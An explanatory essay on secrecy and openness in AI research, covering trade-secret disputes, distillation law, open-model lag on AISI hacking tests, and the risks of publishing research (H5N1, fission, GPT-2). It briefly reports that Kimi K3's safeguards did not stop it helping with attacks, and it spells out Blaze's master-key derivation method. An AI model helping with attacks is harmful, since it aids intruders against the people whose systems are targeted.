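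When only one laboratory opens up, its rivals keep their usual incentives and get its discoveries for free, which makes openness more likely to speed up research. But Bostrom assumes that the laboratory would otherwise have spent the money it gives up on something with no effect on technology. That assumption is reasonable for a wealthy donor. If a company would have spent the money on more computing power and researchers, its openness might slow its own work more than it helps others.

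Bostrom cites a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some assumptions, free inventions from donors drive out so much commercial research that growth falls. In the example above, suppose a charity publishes a method that saves each of the five large companies $15 million. The commercial method, which saves each company $20 million, is now worth only $5 million more to each, or $25 million in total, so nobody will spend $60 million to develop it. The companies may well be better off this year, but they never get the better method.

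OpenAI was voluntarily open at first but later abandoned this policy. When it was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code and would share any patents with the world. It released its first language model, GPT-1, with code and weights, but from GPT-3 onwards it kept the weights and training procedures secret. OpenAI had attributed its growing caution to the danger of misuse, but Björkegren reports that some observers noticed that the secrecy began when the models became commercially useful. Concern about misuse and commercial interest could both explain the change.

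### What bond markets suggest

Investors' reactions to new models might show whether they expect open and closed AI to affect the economy differently. Björkegren looked for such reactions in US government bond yields, the returns investors get for lending to the government. In theory, long-term interest rates should rise if people expect either very fast growth or a catastrophe, because both make saving less worthwhile. An earlier study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields fell around major AI releases, but nearly all the models it covered were closed.

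Björkegren extended the sample to 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. He measured how bond yields changed, relative to their general trend, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, and adjusted for releases that came close together. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. When he pooled all the releases, the effect was close to zero.

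The gap between open and closed releases also appeared in corporate bonds and, to a lesser extent, in inflation-protected bonds. It did not depend on any single release. Open models tend to be weaker than closed ones and are more often Chinese, but neither difference explained the gap. The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, because in some tests the rise was hard to tell from the ordinary trend.

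This is weak evidence about whether openness speeds up research. Investors might expect open models to bring more growth, or more danger, and yields would rise in either case. Björkegren also suggests that open models may lead many kinds of companies to invest in AI, which would increase demand for borrowing now. That would be evidence that open designs spread more widely, but not that people invent more of them. The study also assumes that the timing of companies' releases is unrelated to other news affecting bonds, and its sample of 47 releases is small.

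### How much companies still publish

AI research papers have become more open over the past decade. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among papers reporting experiments, the share with open code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%.

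Companies contributed to this improvement, but Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined notably. From 2018 onwards, company papers tended to be better documented than academic ones. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive edge. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found a similar pattern in funding. Industry paid for less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020, but that share has since fallen by 14%.

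Developers are becoming more secretive about their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models released in 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of them and made it open source for only four. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the number of weights and the amount of training data for several of their largest models.

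*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and business practices. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall is probably because the 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies. But some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 despite publishing model weights, which shows that open weights do not guarantee openness about anything else.

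In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had begun holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models could not be published at all.

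A six-month delay fits the economic argument fairly well, since it gives Google a head start and then lets everyone else learn from the work. Other reported decisions do not fit it. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Hiding an unflattering comparison protects a company's reputation but does not help pay for an invention.

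Companies have also tried to limit what other people publish about them. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they worried about their trade secrets.

### Theory, tools and finished models

None of these studies compares the pace of invention with and without exclusivity, so the overall effect on AI research remains uncertain. Secrecy could have held back research considerably despite the rapid progress of recent years, because growth in computing capacity may have hidden the loss. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

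The case for openness is strongest for theory. A new idea about how networks learn may be useful to hundreds of groups in ways its inventor would never have thought of, and finding it usually costs far less than training a large model. Universities also produce a lot of theory without needing to sell it. Bostrom thought a donor would probably speed up progress more by funding open science, as long as the research was about theory or better processes and not a product that competed with commercial ones.

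Openness probably helps with software tools as well. By 2016, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had all released free software for building neural networks. This benefits the companies because outsiders who use the tools can find bugs and add features, and those who are later hired already know the system. The companies don't make their money by selling these tools, so they lose little by sharing them.

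Finished models are harder to judge, because they are expensive to train and anyone with the weights can sell access without having paid for the training. A rule that forced every developer to publish its weights immediately would probably reduce spending on the largest models, but nobody knows by how much. Companies keep paying to train new closed models even though open-weight ones soon catch up, so a short lead must be worth a lot to them.

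Whether a model competes with its owner's products also matters. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has had more than 2 million users in 190 countries, according to Sherwood News. Sharing it cost Google little business and helped its makers win a Nobel Prize. Google guards Gemini, one of its main products, much more closely.

Training recipes are the most awkward case. A cheaper way to train models is a better process, so by Bostrom's reasoning it is a good candidate for open research. But it is also worth the most to direct competitors, who would otherwise have to find it themselves, so companies are least likely to share it. Non-profit groups can supply some of this knowledge. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with about one-ninetieth as many weights. Stanford HAI credits this to careful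 selection and cleaning of the training data.

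## How do withheld designs spread?

The commercial and safety arguments for secrecy both depend on secrets lasting long enough, either for inventors to recover their costs or for people who defend against misuse to prepare. But rivals rediscover methods, employees take their knowledge to new jobs, and files leak or get stolen. Competitors can also train models on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation that became the subject of a political dispute in the US in 2026.

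### Independent discovery and changing jobs

Independent discovery, which trade secret law allows, is likely in AI because laboratories read the same published research, use similar chips and work on the same problems. Competitors also learn from a product launch that a problem can be solved, even if the developer explains nothing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and kept its training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which reasons in a similar way, along with a paper on how it was trained. It is unclear how much DeepSeek discovered independently, because OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs.

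Engineers who change employers can pass on unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed. They are allowed to use their general skills in a new job but not their old employer's secrets, though the two are hard to separate. California, where several leading laboratories are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, tried to use trade secret law against OpenAI, a rival that had hired its staff. In August 2025 it sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about Grok to take to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the next month. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had shown only that eight employees left for OpenAI around the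 same time.

xAI then added allegations about how OpenAI had recruited Li, including that it asked about his past projects and considered where he would fit best. Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without letting xAI amend it. She regarded such questions as a routine part of hiring, and feared that employers could otherwise be liable whenever they asked about a candidate's previous work.

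xAI has appealed. In its opening brief of 24 August, summarised in MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026), it argued that Lin had misapplied the law and wrongly discounted supporting allegations from former employees. The suit against Li and an FBI investigation were still under way in June, according to heise online's *AI secrets*. Apple sued OpenAI in July, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* points out that the case raises almost the same question of when aggressive hiring becomes theft.

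Even if xAI wins its appeal, it will still have to prove that OpenAI used a stolen secret, and the law firm Beck Reed Riden asks in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* how xAI could ever do so. A model's weights don't record whose advice shaped the training. The owner of the secret would probably need the rival's code, messages or training logs, and usually couldn't demand them until it had survived a motion to dismiss.

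### Leaks and theft

Meta lost control of its first LLaMA model within days. It announced the model on 24 February 2023 and published its code and training details, but gave the weights only to approved researchers and officials. Someone leaked the weights to the public on 3 March. Because Meta had already published the code, the weights were the main thing outsiders still needed to run the model. Meta fought the leak at first, but Björkegren notes that it made the weights of Llama 2 openly downloadable on 18 July, and that developers built many variants of both models.

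The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved Google's computing infrastructure. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account over about a year, starting in May 2022. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding became involved with one Chinese technology company and founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

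In January 2026 a jury found the former Google engineer Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Those charges required proof that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of this. He said that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports.

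The theft convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a Chinese start-up investor) and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that Americans may no longer invest in these entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

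Ding's case is clear evidence that one employee can copy a great deal of confidential material without being stopped, but much weaker evidence that a stolen design soon becomes a working system. Prosecutors described Zhisuan's plans to replicate and upgrade Google's platform, and the company would still have needed chips, money and engineers to carry them out.

### How distillation works

Distillation needs no stolen files. The developer of one model, the *student*, sends questions to another model, the *teacher*, and trains the student to give similar answers. The technique works because a language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, it can train the student to match them by reducing this quantity:

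L = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

Here p(w) is the probability the teacher gives to word w, q(w) is the student's probability for it, and the sum covers every possible next word. Suppose the teacher is completing a sentence about a patient with a fever and gives "infection" 60%, "influenza" 30% and "malaria" 10%. A student that gives these words 20%, 30% and 50% has a loss of about 1.40. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, which reaches its minimum of about 0.90 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Ordinary text would have given the student only the word that came next, without the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives.

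Closed services usually return text and few or no probabilities, so the student's developer has to train on the written answers. This takes more questions, but with enough answers, how often the teacher uses each word roughly matches its probabilities. The student can learn how the teacher lays out a proof, fixes a program or uses a tool, but it can also learn the teacher's mistakes.

Distillation is cheaper than training from scratch mainly because the teacher's developer has already paid to search for correct solutions. If a model solves a hard problem only once in 100 attempts, a laboratory improving it by trial and error has to pay for about 100 attempts to get one success to learn from. Once the teacher is reliable, the student's developer can buy a correct solution for the price of one answer. The student's developer also avoids much of the expense of teaching it language, because the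 student usually starts as a model, often an open-weight one, that has already learned language from a large body of text.

A teacher model's answers do not reveal its training data, the order in which it learned from that data or the experiments that failed, and many different training methods could have produced the same answers. A company that has distilled a model therefore knows what a good answer looks like but not how to make a better teacher. When its rival releases a new model, it may have to distil again or do the research itself.

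The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards. If a developer collects mainly helpful answers and leaves out the refusals, the student gets little training in when to refuse. Michelle Lopes Maldonado similarly warns in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (2026) that a distilled model may inherit a frontier system's abilities without its guardrails.

### The law on distillation

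Closed developers rely first on their terms of service, which commonly forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a competing model. These terms are easier to enforce than a licence on downloaded weights, because every customer must accept them to open an account and the developer can close the account of anyone who breaks them. But, like those licences, they do not bind a company that gets the answers from somebody else, and it is hard to sue a foreign company that used false names.

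A copyright claim looks weak because the distiller does not copy the teacher's weights or code, and the teacher's answers probably have no human author whose work copyright could protect.

Trade secret law fits better in some cases. The teacher's answers are not secret, since any customer can get them, and the law allows reverse engineering. But a developer could argue that opening thousands of accounts under false identities is an improper way to obtain any secrets that can be learned from its model. It would still have to identify a secret that could be learned from the answers. Maldonado thinks trade secret law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, are probably inadequate against large, coordinated operations linked to foreign states.

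In April 2026 the US government began to treat such operations as a national security matter. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act* on 22 April. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* gives the vote as 43 to none. The next day the White House science office issued a memorandum on foreign distillation, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes as part of the same emerging response.

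The House bill would have the government assess "model extraction attacks", publish a list of the foreign entities responsible and allow sanctions against them. Legisletter's *H.R. 8283* summarises the bill's definition of an attack as evading the owner's access controls to query a closed model in order to replicate it or train a competing one. The first names could become public within 210 days of the bill becoming law. In the U.S. Congress's text of the bill, the purpose clause refers to "extracting key technical features" of American models. This is an odd description of distillation, because the distiller gets the model's behaviour and has to work out the technical features independently.

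Maldonado supports the bill but objects that its definition relies too heavily on terms of service, which companies write themselves and change often. She would rather define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each listed entity, because the accusations would probably come from AI companies. Finally, she wants the bill to protect academic research and security testing explicitly. These changes would matter most to a researcher who breaks a company's terms while testing its model for flaws.

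In August a bipartisan group of senators introduced the similar BLADE Act. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reports that the bill would require the government to list foreign distillers. The Commerce Department would then impose export controls on them, and the Treasury would impose financial sanctions. IAPS has suggested using existing powers too, including the law later used against the companies linked to Ding. That law applies only to significant thefts of trade secrets, which are much easier to show when an employee has copied 500 files than when a customer has asked a chatbot questions.

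### The dispute of July 2026

Few people in the industry object to distillation itself, since developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, defended the technique in an open letter. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) calls distillation widely used for improving and evaluating models, and places it in a long tradition of learning from existing technology. The signatories accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern, but wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against those efforts rather than sweeping restrictions on distillation.

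Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that governments should crack down on industrial-scale distillation. He argued that distillation lets China build much better models than its supply of chips would otherwise allow, and so partly escape US limits on chip sales. He thought it could not make Chinese models equal to American ones, but could bring them within a few months of the frontier. He cared little whether the distilled models were then released openly, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military and security services.

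The two sides are closer than they first appear. Amodei endorsed the letter's call for targeted measures and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. They differ mainly over which distillation to act against. The signatories would pursue what is unlawful, but it is unclear whether distilling a rival's model against its terms is legally more than a breach of contract. Amodei would act against operations because of their scale and the government he believes is behind them. That would cover more of what worries him, but somebody would have to decide how many questions make an operation "industrial" and how to prove state backing.

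Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs a model. These interests do not make either argument wrong, but they are a good reason to prefer Maldonado's test, which is based on fraud and evasion, not on how much an AI company dislikes a competitor.

Licensing could settle some of these disputes without a new law. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, suggests that closed laboratories sell distillation rights to American developers of open-weight models. The fees would pay the laboratories for some of their research, but licensing would not stop others from distilling their models without paying.

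### How far behind open models are

If secrets lasted for years, open-weight models would probably be much further behind closed ones. Most estimates measure the gap by how old a closed model is when an open one matches it, but they use different tests.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that the lag is six months to a year. Zhang says the *International AI Safety Report* repeated this estimate, so the two figures should count as one. Zhang presents it as a general lag in capability and does not say which tests it came from.

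The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also estimated how far open models lag behind the frontier. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data and gave a gap of four to eight months. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of four to seven months, based on the institute's own tests of hacking ability. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

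| Source | Lag of open-weight models | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Zhang | 6–12 months | Capability in general |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6–12 months | Repeats Epoch AI's estimate |
| AISI, trends report | 4–8 months | Capability, from external data |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months | Hacking ability, in AISI's own tests |

AISI based the July figure on two kinds of test. In one, models tried 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the other, models had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines by completing 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven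 months earlier.

AISI regards the network test as weaker evidence than the separate tasks because there were fewer networks than tasks. No one was defending the networks against the attack, either. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

A four-month gap also does not mean that an open model will match today's best closed model in four months. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched closed models from before those jumps. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them.

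### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how much the gap depends on the ability tested. By September 2026, two months after its launch, Hedlin was listing it among the most capable open-weight models. Raschka estimates that the leading open-weight model is about three months behind, which suggests that such models are close to the frontier overall.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a much larger gap when they jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 and set a record for open-weight models, but remained far behind the leading American ones. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models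 averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 could not manage the hardest levels. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. That is plausible, because closed models refuse many requests for help with hacking, and a model trained on their answers can't learn from the ones they withhold. But Moonshot might also have spent less on training the model to hack, or had too little computing power to match the American companies. Kimi K3's strength in other areas doesn't prove that Moonshot distilled anything, either. The company could have reached the same level through published research, its own discoveries or experienced new staff, and probably used some combination of these.

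Test scores alone cannot show how a developer caught up with a closed laboratory. Laboratory records of thousands of linked accounts asking systematic questions would be better evidence, and the developer's own training data would be better still. Similar wording in the two models' answers is much weaker evidence, because the web now contains so much chatbot-written text that a new model can pick up another model's phrases even if its developer never queried that model.

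## When does published research help attackers more than defenders?

A published discovery is available both to people who want to misuse it and to people who want to prevent misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a framework for estimating which group gains more. They call the result the *offence-defence balance of knowledge*, adapting a term from international relations for how much a weapon favours attack over defence.

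The framework covers only deliberate misuse. It also leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and better science, so research that helps attackers slightly more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

### What attackers gain

Publication matters less if attackers would get the knowledge anyway. They might discover it themselves, learn it from other attackers, or get it from a leak or a departing employee.

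Publishing research also helps attackers less if they can't use it. They have to notice the research, understand it and have whatever else it requires, such as money or equipment. A paper on cloning voices is little use to a fraudster who can't program, but a free voice-cloning app would be very useful. Even defensive research sometimes helps attackers, because someone who knows how a detector recognises machine-written text can learn to evade it.

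Publication helps attackers most when they can use a piece of knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". In the made-up example below, the last column is the product of the other two.

| Attacker | Chance it could use the published knowledge | Chance it would not have it otherwise | Chance that publication makes the difference |
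|---|---|---|---|
| Lone fraudster | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Organised criminal group | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Major intelligence service | 99% | 5% | 5% |

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to consider all wrongdoers, including those with less talent and computing power than an intelligence service. Researchers who think only about intelligence services will conclude that publishing is almost harmless.

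Who benefits from published research depends on what the researcher releases. A new scientific insight mostly helps skilled groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, because experts could have written it from the paper. Model weights help groups that couldn't afford to train the model.

Attackers also need a reason to use a technique. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes a progression in which attackers learn of a technique, build a working tool from it, and keep using the tool if it benefits them. Voice cloning could go through these stages quickly because phone scams already exist and callers in the US can easily fake their number. Ovadya and Whittlestone call the progression an "access ratchet" because people rarely lose access to a tool once it is easy to use. They warn against taking comfort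 when nobody has misused a technique yet, since one convenient app might be enough to make abuse widespread.

### What defenders gain

Defenders benefit only if the research tells them something new and they can use it. A warning is most valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and the researcher has found one of them. If a technology has a single obvious misuse, defenders probably know about it already. Large online platforms employ many AI researchers, so they may well discover a threat on their own.

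Shevlane and Dafoe add three considerations that apply only to defenders:

- **How many more people will work on a solution.** Publication can draw in researchers who would otherwise never have heard of the problem.
- **Whether an effective solution exists.** Some weaknesses disappear with a small change, while others are part of how a system works. Some attacks overwhelm any defence.
- **How hard the solution is to spread.** The owner of a website can fix it once for every visitor, but a change to people's habits or equipment has to reach each of them.

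Knowledge about attacking may also be useless for defence. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a uranium enrichment centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

### If someone else will publish soon

Researchers often defend publishing a risky paper by predicting that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this prediction and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If five groups make the same discovery and each expects the other four to publish, all five may publish even though they would all have preferred that nobody did.

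The best reply is that a researcher controls only their own group's decision, not the whole field's. If a rival is certain to publish next month, withholding the paper delays attackers by a month at most, while the researcher loses the credit and defenders may lose a more careful account of the danger. The framework also looks inconsistent, because it counts what attackers would discover for themselves but not what they would read in a rival's paper, even though they end up with the same knowledge either way.

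Restraint is more promising in a small field whose members talk to each other. Suppose each of the other groups has a 10% chance of publishing within a year, independently of the rest. The chance that none of them publishes is 59% (0.9⁵) with five other groups, but only 12% with 20.

But researchers who say that someone else is about to publish are often guessing. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) admit in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that when OpenAI announced GPT-2, it did not know how soon others would match the model. OpenAI could also find out little about how attempts to replicate it were going. A sensible compromise is to use Shevlane and Dafoe's question when setting norms for a field, and to let a rival's plans affect a particular decision only when there is good evidence of them.

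### Software flaws and master keys

The same factors give very different results in other fields.

| | Software flaw | Master-key weakness | H5N1 influenza | Nuclear fission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often | Many already had it | Uncertain | Other countries' physicists were close |
| Could they apply it? | Often easily | Yes, with simple tools | Only with laboratory skills | Only with a state's resources |
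| Is there a fix? | Usually a patch | Different locks, or no master key | Partial: monitoring, vaccines, drugs | No adequate defence |
| Does the fix spread easily? | Usually, through updates | No, building by building | No, country by country | Not applicable |

Publishing research on software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a good chance of finding an unpublished flaw. Computer security researchers therefore practise *coordinated disclosure*, in which they tell the software's maker about a flaw and give it time to prepare a patch before publishing.

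Locks are harder to patch. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) showed that anyone with an ordinary key to one lock in a building, a metal file and a few blank keys could work out the master key to all the locks. At each notch, the lock accepts the depth of either the ordinary key or the master key. An attacker can therefore try other depths at one notch of the ordinary key until the lock opens, which reveals the master key's depth there, and then repeat this for the other notches. With six notches and eight possible depths, this takes at most 6 × 7 = 42 attempts, although there are 262,144 possible keys.

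A few lock designs resisted the attack, but the only complete remedy was to replace the system with one that had no master key. Blaze first sent the details privately to locksmiths, police and security experts. He published them a few months later, after seeing some evidence that the details were circulating among criminals.

Many locksmiths were furious. Blaze (2003) recalls in *Keep it secret, stupid!* that most of their letters complained both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. People told him the trade had known about it for more than 50 years without warning customers.

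Shevlane and Dafoe use this case to show that disclosure does less good when a fix is expensive. That was true for the owners of existing locks, who were more exposed for a while. But many burglars and students already knew the trick, while the people choosing locks did not. Publication let future buyers choose better locks, so it may well have favoured defenders in the long run.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

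In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the US, altered the H5N1 avian influenza virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) notes that the natural virus had killed more than half of the few people it was known to have infected, but did not pass from person to person.

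The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals *Science* and *Nature* should publish the work. In December 2011 the board, which could only advise, unanimously recommended removing the details that others would need to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals agreed in principle, provided the government developed a way to handle the information. When the board met again in March 2012, there was still no secure way to share the details with the health officials who needed them.

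At that meeting the board reviewed revised papers and new information, and changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data and methods after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought that neither paper would enable misuse in the near term, and that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and doubted that existing monitoring could detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

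*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports Fouchier's own argument that terrorists had much easier options than modifying bird flu. This is reasonable for a small terrorist group but weaker for a state with good laboratories. It also leaves out honest scientists who might repeat the experiment and accidentally let the virus escape. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, add that all of the mutations already existed in natural strains, though not together in one strain. They might have combined naturally, which made the research more valuable as a warning.

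The US National Institutes of Health endorsed publication of two H5N1 papers in April 2012. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the Dutch government was still holding up one of them, Fouchier's, under export-control law, a type of law the US had once used against cryptography. Both papers came out within a few months.

Later policy applied at an earlier stage of the research. Influenza researchers had begun a voluntary pause in January 2012, which lasted about a year. In 2013 the US health department introduced a special review before it would fund such experiments. Epstein considers the review's most important condition to be that the virus could evolve naturally, because otherwise scientists might create the only source of the disease they were studying. Another condition was that researchers expected to share the results broadly. Deciding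 before funding is better than deciding when a manuscript is ready, because by then the virus and the knowledge both exist.

### The physicists' silence on fission

Physicists tried to keep nuclear research secret before any government required it. In early 1939, soon after German chemists had split uranium, the physicist Leo Szilard saw that a chain reaction might be possible if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. He asked colleagues not to publish their neutron measurements. Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller and Victor Weisskopf supported him, and Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed.

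Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris rejected the proposal for secrecy. He replied that it was reasonable but had come too late, because the American press had already reported related work. On 22 April his team published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission in *Nature*. Two days later the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. By then, Szilard and Fermi had given up on secrecy and published their own results.

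A second attempt in 1940 went better. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee that could recommend delaying them. Louis Turner's paper on how uranium might be turned into a new bomb material stayed unpublished until 1946. Fermi also agreed, again reluctantly, to withhold measurements showing that pure graphite could work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite and got a discouraging result, probably because his graphite was impure. The German project relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much Bothe's mistake mattered.

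Stopping publication could also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too.

The 1939 agreement to withhold research ended after a single refusal. By 1940 the war had made physicists more willing to cooperate, and the editors gave them a way to do it. Withholding the work also did little harm to defenders, because knowing how to build a nuclear bomb does not help much in protecting a city from one.

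### GPT-2 and Grover

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue a piece of writing with fairly coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and abuse. It published only the smallest version at first, with 124 million weights, then released the larger ones in stages: 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security.

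OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks. Researchers at Cornell University selected the most readable news stories written by GPT-2 and asked people to judge them. People found stories from the 355-million-weight model credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger models about 75% of the time, similar to the rate for real *New York Times* articles. At the Middlebury Institute, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce consistent propaganda. OpenAI also watched online forums and saw people discuss misuse, but found no significant progress towards it. It could not observe what states or sophisticated criminals were doing in private.

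A team at the University of Washington released more. Its model, Grover, was designed to write fake news so that researchers could study the threat. In June 2019 the team published the code and the smaller models' weights, and gave the largest model to more than 30 research teams that applied. It released the largest model's weights to everyone several months later.

The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, by team member Rowan Zellers, gives several reasons. Zellers thought that Grover's articles were not yet good enough to do much damage, and that propagandists would still need a lot of human labour to direct it. The largest model cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious attacker could build a bigger one. Grover could also recognise its own articles with 92–97% accuracy, depending on what the team assumed about the attacker, so Zellers argued that defenders needed the generator.

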